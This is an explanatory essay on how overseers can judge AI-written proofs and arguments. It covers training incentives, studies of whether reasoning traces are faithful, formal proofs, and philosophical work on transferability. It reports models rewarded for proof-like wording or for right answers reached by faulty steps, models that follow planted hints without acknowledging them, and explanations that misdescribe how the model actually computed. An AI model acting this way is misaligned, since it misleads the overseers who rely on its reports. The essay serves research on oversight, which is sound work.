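# How far to trust deductive-looking arguments written by AI

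## Valid arguments, sound arguments and the overseer's problem

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, scientific derivations and arguments that a technology is safe. Many of these look like strict deductions, moving step by step from stated premises to a conclusion that seems to follow with certainty. Such a text can read smoothly and still contain an error. This is a problem for an overseer, meaning a person or group that must decide whether to accept or act on an AI system's output.

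A small case shows the difficulty. In reply to a question about prime numbers, a chatbot might produce the following argument.

> **Claim.** If *p* is a prime number greater than 3, then *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24.
>
> 1. *p*² − 1 = (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1).
> 2. Since *p* is odd, *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are both even, so their product is a multiple of 4.
> 3. One of the three consecutive numbers *p* − 1, *p*, *p* + 1 is a multiple of 3. It cannot be *p*, so it is one of the two even numbers. That number is a multiple of 6, and so is the product.
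> 4. The product is a multiple of 4 and of 6. Since 4 × 6 = 24, it is a multiple of 24.

The claim is true. For example, 5² − 1 is 24, 7² − 1 is 48 and 11² − 1 is 120. But step 4 is wrong, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. A correct proof needs a stronger step 2. One of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, a multiple of both is a multiple of 24.

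A premise is a statement offered in support of an argument's conclusion, and an inference is the move from some statements to another. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion if true, from inductive ones, whose premises are meant only to give some grounds for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true.

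By this standard the chatbot's argument is invalid. Its last step has the same form as "12 is a multiple of 4 and of 6, therefore 12 is a multiple of 24", which has a true premise and a false conclusion. Someone could defend the step by adding the premise that any multiple of two numbers is also a multiple of their product, but that premise is false, so the argument would then be valid but unsound. Which label fits depends on how much the reader fills in, and with ordinary prose an overseer often has to fill in a lot before there is anything definite to check.

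None of this counts against the claim about primes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reader cannot reject a conclusion merely by finding a flaw in one argument for it. The practical worry is that a reader who already believes the conclusion, or has tested it on a few primes, has little reason to look hard at step 4. An international group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics in June 2026. According to the summary in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one of the five risks the declaration lists is that a proof can look convincing and contain an almost invisible error.

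### What training rewards

Language models write these arguments. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text as input and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so even a proof is written one word or fragment at a time.

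Developers first train the network on an enormous body of existing writing, adjusting the weights so that the words people wrote become more probable. This writing includes many proofs, and in most of them the sentence after "therefore" does follow from the sentences before it. To predict such text well, a network has to learn a good deal of mathematics, because often no shallower pattern determines the next line. But developers measure its success by how closely it matches what people wrote. The correct ending of the proof above has 8 and 3 where the faulty one has 4 and 6, and the two sentences otherwise hardly differ, so a network can come very close to the right text and still get the mathematics wrong.

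*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the two stages that usually come next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model how to answer problems in standard formats. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a program scores each one 1 if the final number matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training then makes high-scoring solutions more probable. The program does not score the working because automatically judging every step of a proof in ordinary language is, according to the lectures, extremely difficult.

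Suppose the question had been to find the largest number that divides *p*² − 1 for every prime *p* above 3, which is 24. The chatbot's argument would have earned full marks, and training would have made everything in it a little more likely next time, including the faulty step 4. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model with this kind of training and sorted its right answers with bad working into six types. One is generalisation from a handful of cases, such as checking that *n*² + *n* is even for 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that it is even for all *n*. Another is numerical coincidence, for which their example is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes.

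Training can also directly reward the form of an argument. A sample program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.3 for stating a final answer in a recognisable format, and 0.2 if the text contains the word "Step" or "Therefore". A wrong answer that meets the last two conditions scores 0.5. This short illustrative listing is only weak evidence of what the leading laboratories do, but it shows how easily a model can be rewarded for using the vocabulary of proof, whether or not it has proved anything.

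Rewarding correct answers also rewards valid reasoning, because valid reasoning is usually the most dependable way to reach them on an unfamiliar problem. Some developers now go further and score the reasoning itself. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training that first scores final answers, then has a second AI model judge whether the whole solution is valid, rigorous and complete. This takes more computation and creates a new weakness, since the model in training may learn to write whatever the scoring model favours.

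These facts about training are why people often call language models heuristic. A heuristic is a procedure that usually gives the right result but does not guarantee it. Step 4 uses one, the rule that a multiple of *a* and of *b* is a multiple of *a* × *b*. The rule works whenever *a* and *b* share no factor greater than 1, which is the case for about 61 per cent of pairs of whole numbers (exactly 6/π²). Anyone who had seen it mainly in such cases would find it reliable. Training keeps the weight adjustments that raised the score, and none of the stages above adds a rule that blocks invalid steps. Calling a model heuristic therefore means that nothing in how it works guarantees that its arguments are valid, not that it is guessing or often wrong.

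An outsider can't settle the matter by looking inside the model either. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares the situation with chess, where anyone can train a network that beats a grandmaster, but nobody can look at its matrices of numbers and explain what chess insight it uses. Experiments give indirect hints. Mang and colleagues made their small model answer problems without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for between 33 and 73 per cent of problems, depending on the problem set. For problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without any derivation, the figure was 83 per cent. They suspect that the model partly remembers answers from its training text, though the experiment cannot rule out other shortcuts.

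### Four questions about one text

An overseer with an AI-written argument in hand can ask four different things about it.

1. Is the conclusion true?
2. Does each step follow from what comes before it?
3. Are the premises true?
4. Does the text report how the model got there?

If the steps of an argument follow and its premises are true, its conclusion is also true, which is the appeal of deduction. But valid steps don't show that the premises are true, and an argument with a faulty step or a false premise can still have a true conclusion.

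A conclusion can be true even when the steps leading to it are invalid. One problem in the collection of Mang and colleagues asks for all pairs of functions *f* and *g* that satisfy a certain equation for every positive whole number *n*. The model tries two pairs, finds that each leads to a contradiction, and then proposes *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1 without deriving them, checking this pair only for *n* = 1. In trying to show that no other pair works, it misreads "apply *f* twice" as "square *n*" and ends with an equation unrelated to the problem. The final answer is correct, so a marker checking it against an answer key would not have noticed these errors.

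An argument can also be valid when its premises are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that all toasters are made of gold and all golden things are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Those premises are obviously false, but the same structure is more persuasive in an argument such as "every system that passes this test is harmless; this system passes the test; therefore it is harmless". That argument is valid too, so the only doubt is whether its first premise is true, which logic can't settle.

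An inference can be bad even when its premises and conclusion are all true. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who reasons that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives at the Vatican and every pope lives there. Every statement in that argument was true during his papacy, but the encyclopedia compares it to another argument of the same form: basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball. This failure matters especially for anyone who reviews AI output by checking each sentence as a separate fact, because that reviewer would find nothing wrong with the pope argument.

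A valid argument may not show how the model reached its answer. Many models write out their working before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short at successive points, forcing the model to answer at once, and measuring how far the probability of its answer differed from the probability with the full trace. A score near 0 means that the cuts made almost no difference. After training on graded answers, one small model scored below 0.1 on 18 of 40 tasks. On those tasks, the answer was largely settled before the model wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning might still be valid and the answer correct, but the text would justify the answer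 without recording how the model reached it. The study used small models and short puzzles, so the figure may not apply to the strongest current systems. A trace can also be faithful when the reasoning is invalid, as when a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes and writes that it did so.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

Some texts make it easier than others to check whether each step follows. An ordinary proof in a mathematical journal is prose written for experts, so it skips whatever the intended reader can supply and cites earlier theorems without proving them again. If one of these gaps hides a mistake, a referee has to notice it.

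A formal proof leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. In the definition Nesterov gives, which goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, a formal proof is a list of statements *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ in a precise artificial language. Each entry *A*ᵢ must either be one of the agreed axioms or come after two entries that support it, some statement *A*ⱼ and the statement "*A*ⱼ implies *A*ᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. Checking the list takes patience but no insight, because at each line the checker only has to recognise an axiom or find the two supporting entries. The chatbot's step 4 would fail this check. The list would have to include the statement that every multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24, which cannot be derived from true axioms because it is false for 12.

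Hilbert's definition describes an ideal, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article that strictly follows it. The looser practice causes more trouble as proofs get longer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and it wasn't confirmed until November 2026, when a computer checked a formal version.

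A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that lets people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language. Its small core program, the kernel, checks every step. A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the claim the overseer cares about.

### More arguments than readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal AI model. The manuscripts report progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Each result took about three hours of computing on average, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt.

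In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee notes that reviewing a long technical paper can take years. A senior colleague of hers looked up the release's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Even at an optimistic one week per manuscript, one reader would need almost fourteen years for the whole release, and no one reader knows all the fields. OpenAI had acknowledged eight months earlier that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which discussed a much smaller set of research-level proofs.

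The manuscripts also depend on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader who verifies all 62 pages has still taken two premises on trust. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error, along with two others that had used its construction.

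Understanding the results will take longer than verifying them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes of human mathematicians understanding all 372 as a matter of "if and when", though he expects the ideas to prove fruitful. Formal proofs ease the shortage of readers only where someone has supplied them. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45 per cent of the papers arrived with some Lean code. For the others, an overseer at first had only the text to judge by.

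## What the written steps reveal about how the model reached its conclusion

A reasoning trace that faithfully records how the model reached its conclusion can look exactly like one that doesn't, so researchers have to run experiments on the model to tell them apart. An overseer who has only the text therefore can't count on careful reading to reveal a guess, a borrowed answer or an unstated motive.

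*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into conditions that an experiment can test. The written steps must affect the answer, so if replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, that step played no part. The conclusion must depend on the steps rather than on something the model had settled beforehand. The steps must also disclose every important cause of the answer. The paper treats correct reasoning as desirable but not strictly required.

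### Changing the steps

The simplest experiments alter the trace and watch the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, define three alterations: removing the trace, rewording it without changing its meaning, and replacing it with an equally long trace from an unrelated task. For removal, their score is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*),

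where *p* is the probability of the model's answer with the trace and *q* its probability without. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the score is about 0.91, which means that the model needed the trace. If *p* and *q* are equal, the score is 0.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately. They shift the numbers in one step by a small random amount, add the words "The final result is", and record how probable the model's original answer still is. They then repeat the test after also shifting the numbers in all the earlier steps, to account for steps that check earlier work. Changing the numbers in a check makes no difference while the work it checks is intact, but once that work is wrong, a model that uses the check can recover the right answer from it. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

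The latest version of the study includes models from 2026. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. A score that low means that changing the step moves the probability of the answer by no more than half a percentage point, averaged over the two tests. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Decorative steps can be correct, and they alternate with working steps within a single trace.

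Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from traces by another large model barely reduced accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly ruined it. The first result is weaker evidence against the written steps than it may seem, because a student's worked solution could often lose half its lines and still lead a reader to the answer.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point in a model's written reasoning after which steps stop mattering. They corrupted one step, such as by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", cut off everything after it, and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. They report that confidence falls most when the corrupted step is 70 to 85 per cent of the way through, and that later steps add little or even do harm.

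The evidence for that figure is thin. It comes from three models from 2023 and 2024, with about 7 to 9 billion weights each, and 100 examples of each of three tasks. On a logic puzzle about invented creatures, two of the three models showed the peak at the last step, so there were no later steps to ignore. The method also removes the later steps, so a small effect near the end may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough. Zhao and colleagues compared traces cut at the same point and found that later steps mattered more on average. An overseer therefore has no good reason to treat any fixed portion of a trace as filler.

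Ye and colleagues found that the effect of corrupting a written step depends heavily on the task. On school arithmetic problems, it removed almost all the confidence of two models and about 60 per cent of the third's. On the creature puzzles, the third model, Gemma-2-9B, got 99 per cent right and became more confident in the right answer when a step was wrong, so its answers to those puzzles clearly did not depend on the steps it had written.

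### Training on the wrong traces

Other experiments changed the traces from which a model learns. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), for example, describes training a model on 50,000 mazes, each with a trace of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. The trace lists every square the algorithm considers and every square it has finished with, so a program can check it line by line.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University found in 2025 that training a model on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning traces instead of correct ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid one before giving the right solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University had shown that strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought.

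These results show that adding meaningless text can help a model. But meaning may still matter in a model trained on ordinary writing, since one wrong sum in the written steps can be enough to destroy the model's confidence in the answer.

### Planting a hint

Altering the steps cannot reveal what the trace leaves out, so researchers test for omissions by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. In one version a Stanford professor favoured that answer, in another the model had supposedly given it in an earlier conversation, and in a third it came from a stolen answer key. Across the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The hint very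 probably caused those switches, so a faithful trace should mention it.

An AI judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time but their supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. This is a problem for overseers, because people remind chatbots of earlier answers far more often than they give them stolen ones.

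The exact percentages deserve little weight. A different judging procedure gave 82.6 per cent on the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, but an earlier study with less explicit hints gave it 39 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than models without that training.

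Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for telltale words such as "professor", which appeared in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Most overseers therefore see only the text from which an influence is most likely to be missing.

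### Tracing the internal computation

Researchers cannot yet tell from a proof-writing model's weights how it reaches its conclusions, but they have made progress on small tasks. In their main technique, activation patching, they copy some of the network's internal values from a run on one problem into a run on another and see whether the answer changes. If it does, those values carried information that the answer depended on.

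*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, released between 2021 and 2024, that answered sums immediately, without written working. Given "226 − 68 =", Llama 3 8B combined the effects of many neurons, which are small units of the network, instead of subtracting column by column. Each neuron responded to a rough feature of the sum. One became active when the result was between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single neuron picked out 158, but their combined effects raised its probability more than that of any other number.

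About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce right answers, and the researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the sums that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The researchers called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When the model got a sum wrong, many rules still applied, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

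Later work complicates this account. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a wide range of models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, which looks more like a method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps of researchers, one with evidence of real algorithms and the other with evidence of partial rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines how far the same neurons are used for word problems and computer code, which researchers are still working out.

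All of this concerns sums done in one go, but writing out the steps changes the computation. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it must produce a word. Once the model has written down a result, the next run through the layers can start from it. Researchers have found components that attend to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

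Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model uses the content of its written steps to reach its answer. Each puzzle lists facts about made-up words, and the model must follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each result. They replaced the model's internal values at the words of one step with values from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to a specific word that they had worked out in advance.

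With Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, this happened 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when the values were pasted in at a random place. The rate for the still smaller Qwen3-1.7B was 54.8 per cent, falling from 68 per cent on two-step chains to 30 per cent on six-step ones. Editing only the written word gave a rate of 88.2 per cent for the larger model, so experiments that change only the text may overstate how much a model relies on its steps.

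Other studies examine when the model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal values partway through the trace. They also had another AI model try to predict the answer from the text alone. They studied two large models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

On questions that mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal values moved towards the answer together. The gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the text's was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gaps differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227. The models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses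 where the probe also registered a large shift, which suggests that these passages were not mere imitation.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, got less encouraging results from nine models with 7 to 32 billion weights. At each step they checked whether the internal values already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58 per cent were steps written after the internal signal had stopped changing, and replacing the text of such steps left accuracy unchanged. Here too, agreement depended more on the task than on the model, ranging from 4 to 92 per cent.

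A model's internal values can also lead to the right answer when its written solution is wrong. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied the values at a single word of a written solution into a run in which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. For over 99 per cent of school arithmetic problems, at least one transplant produced the right answer, including nearly all the problems that the written solution had got wrong. This measure is generous because they tried every word at about half the layers, and random values also worked in a fifth of the successful cases.

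These studies all use questions with short answers, not proofs, and examine when or why the model arrives at its answer. Someone who requests a proof usually states the conclusion in the request, so it is normal for the model to commit to it early, as a mathematician does when setting out to prove a conjecture. For proofs, the interesting question would be whether the model used its earlier lemmas to find the later ones, which these studies don't test.

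### Kambhampati and Bubeck

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the phrase "reasoning trace" misleads people. They prefer "intermediate tokens", a token being a word or word fragment. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he thinks a model instead performs "approximate retrieval" over its training text, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He argues that describing a method step by step is much harder for a system trained this way than guessing the solution. In his view, the intermediate text adds words to the model's input that make a good answer more likely to come next, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory.

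This hypothesis explains why models can succeed with irrelevant traces or dots, why researchers can delete some steps without loss, and why models can write a wrong step and still finish correctly. It also fits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where developers can check results automatically and reward whatever text came before a success. Kambhampati does not deny that the models solve hard problems.

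In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that those results were wrong and reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He described the model behind OpenAI's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, as "reasoning like a human would", without a proof assistant.

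His side has a stronger case than the one he makes. Nobody had solved the unit distance problem, so the model had no finished solution to retrieve. The network has a limited number of layers, so a long chain of dependent calculations has to pass through the text at some point. Several experiments also gave better results for stronger models or harder problems. Qwen3-4B relied on its steps more than Qwen3-1.7B did, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1's traces kept pace with its internal values on difficult science. Every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

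How far the objection about age applies depends on the study.

| Study | Newest model tested | Year of release |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 | 2024 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Qwen3-4B | 2025 |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 |
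| Young | Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 |

The findings about the bag of heuristics and the cut-off point come from old, small models, and an overseer should treat them as describing past models only. Decorative steps still appear in newer models, since a third of Kimi-K2.6's steps had almost no effect. No study in the table covers GPT-5.5 or any later OpenAI model, and outsiders cannot run most of these experiments on models whose weights and raw traces are private. Even for the unit distance proof, OpenAI released only a summary of the trace, which two human experts had rewritten with help from another OpenAI model.

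Bubeck's reply also concerns accuracy, which Apple's puzzles tested, and a model can become far more accurate without its traces becoming more faithful. Safety researchers reported late in 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The evidence so far supports reading a trace as a partial record of how the model reached its answer, and a more complete one on problems the model cannot solve without writing out steps.

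That a model reasons as people do is also less reassuring than it sounds. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. People chose the right ending 71 per cent of the time. In one scenario, coffee is on the table and someone turns on the stove. Some 79 per cent of people saw that the coffee would get colder, but when stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 per cent saw that the stew would.

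The models made mistakes similar to people's. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the problems again, and even justified them, so carelessness does not explain the human mistakes. Switching off the model components that respond to subject matter, such as coffee or stew, reduced the resemblance to human answers more than switching off those that respond to the abstract relation. The strongest models scored higher than the people, with 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87 per cent for GPT-5.2, and shared fewer of their errors.

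If people match patterns too, signs of pattern matching are not enough to show that a model isn't reasoning. But a model that reasons like a person will still need someone to check its work. The study covers quick judgements about kitchens and compass directions, which are very different from proofs. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people often manage formal deduction only with outside help, such as diagrams or pen and paper. A written proof is help of that kind, and others can check it no matter how its author came up with the idea.

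### When an overseer needs a faithful trace

A model's explanation can be unfaithful even when the method it describes is valid, as in a case that Barez and colleagues retell. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, added 36 and 59 partly by calculation and partly with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the correct answer, 95, but the model had not used it. Conversely, a model in Young's experiment that wrote "the professor favours C, so the answer is C" would have faithfully described a bad argument.

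An overseer who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs valid steps, and validity depends only on the text. If the model gives a false account of how it found a lemma, that does no harm as long as the lemma follows and the reader can tell that it does, which is itself difficult.

Unfaithfulness is sometimes visible in the written steps, which helps an overseer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace in which the model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. The final answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it, so the overseer has to repair the argument or reject it.

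Faithfulness matters more when the conclusion rests on the model's judgement. Suppose that a model recommends a treatment and lists its reasons. Each reason may be true and relevant even though the recommendation came from something unlisted, such as the preference the doctor expressed in the question. Checking the reasons would not reveal this, and they would be a poor guide to what the model will recommend for the next patient. Many researchers already treat a model's written steps as a view of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and 21.7 per cent relied on the steps in this way, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

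An overseer who can only send questions to the model can still run the hint experiment by submitting the same case with and without a suggested answer. If the recommendation changes and the stated reasons never mention the suggestion, those reasons are incomplete. If the recommendation stays the same, the overseer has ruled out only the influences they tested. Detecting that a model used a lookup table when its written steps describe carrying digits requires access to the network itself.

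## Whether it matters how an argument was produced

An overseer usually can't find out how a model arrived at an argument. There is a good case that this doesn't matter for a proof if the reader has seen that every step follows from the earlier ones, because whether a step follows doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But if the reader hasn't checked some of the steps, the only grounds for believing those are facts about where the argument came from.

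### Convinced by the steps alone

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would come to believe its conclusion just by considering each step. Readers must already accept the premises and be able to see that the steps follow, but they don't have to take anything on the author's word. A proof can skip steps and still be transferable if experts in the field can see how to fill the gaps. Easwaran uses transferability to describe what mathematicians accept for publication, and leaves open whether they should require it.

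Easwaran introduced the idea to explain why mathematicians refuse to count the Miller–Rabin test as a proof. To test quickly whether a large number *n* is prime, a computer picks numbers below *n* at random and does a short calculation with each. A number is called a witness if its calculation proves that *n* is not prime. Michael Rabin proved that if *n* is not prime, at least three-quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, so the chance that *k* random picks all miss them is at most 1 in 4ᵏ. That is less than one in a million for ten picks and less than one in a trillion for twenty.

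Suppose a paper reports a test of whether 91 is prime, using the numbers 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53 and 62. The test is to raise each number to the 45th power and divide by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90, and it is for all ten numbers. A reader can confirm every calculation. But 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime. Of the 90 numbers below it, 18 give a remainder of 1 or 90, and the ten in the paper are all among them.

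The calculations don't show whether the author picked the numbers at random or chose them because they pass. The reader has to trust the author on that point, which is why Easwaran says the argument does not transfer. Selection does not weaken a proof. If an author tries a thousand proofs and publishes the only one that works, that proof is as good as if it had been the first one tried.

In the blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes connects transferability with the origins of deduction, which she traces to debates in Plato's Academy between a proponent, who tried to establish a conclusion, and an opponent, who tried to block it. When people began writing such arguments down, the opponent was no longer present, but writers still had to find steps to which no opponent could give a counterexample. She calls this a "built-in opponent". Such an opponent could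 give 12 as a counterexample to step 4 of the chatbot's argument about primes.

An opponent has no reason to trust the proponent, so a proof has to convince a reader who assumes that the author may be careless or dishonest. On this view, an unreliable machine is just another author that proofs are meant to cope with. Dutilh Novaes recalls that in 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Other mathematicians looked for a mistake, Terence Tao soon found one, and Nelson withdrew the claim. The argument failed despite Nelson's reputation, and by the same reasoning a model's lack of reputation is no reason to reject a correct argument.

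### Running the test again

Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, argued that if mathematicians care about avoiding error, they have no good reason to reject the Miller–Rabin test. He compares it with trial division, which checks whether a number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For a 30-digit number, trial division can take about a million billion divisions, any of which could go wrong, whereas the Miller–Rabin test needs perhaps twenty short calculations. Trial division is therefore more likely to give a wrong answer, even though it counts as a proof.

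Easwaran replied that Fallis had considered only what individual mathematicians need, and that transferability serves the whole community by keeping every argument open to inspection. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis (2013) accepts that such collective goals are important but argues that they do not explain why mathematicians reject these tests completely.

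Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects more directly that a reader who doubts the author's random numbers can pick others. Easwaran had considered this and held that a run with new numbers has different steps, so the reader has not received the author's proof. Jackson answers that readers of ordinary proofs also supply some steps themselves. To confirm that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader cross-multiplies and another compares decimals, and nobody concludes that the proof has failed to transfer.

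Jackson's point is more useful to an overseer. If the overseer reran the test on 91 with ten random numbers of their own, it would fail to show that 91 is composite only about once in ten million times, and they wouldn't have to trust the author. Some lines in AI-written arguments can also be checked by rerunning the work. A model may write that it searched every case up to a million and found no exception, or that a program returned 17. The overseer can't confirm by reasoning alone that these events took place, so they have to repeat the work or not rely on the result.

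Even after repeated tests, nobody knows that *n* is prime, only that it very probably is. Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that anyone who claims to know from the test that *n* is prime must also claim to know, of each untested number below *n*, that it is not a witness. This is like claiming to know that a lottery ticket will lose because it is very unlikely to win, which most philosophers deny is knowledge.

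An overseer who has to act can usually accept trillion-to-one odds against error, whether or not they amount to knowledge. But Rabin proved that his primality test achieves those odds for every number *n*. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a language model, and people know its error rate only from its record.

### An addition that goes wrong later

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that no track record can be good enough. They imagine a future model that has passed every test anyone has set it, and adapt a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Tanswell and Berg raise the limit to a total larger than any that people have used.

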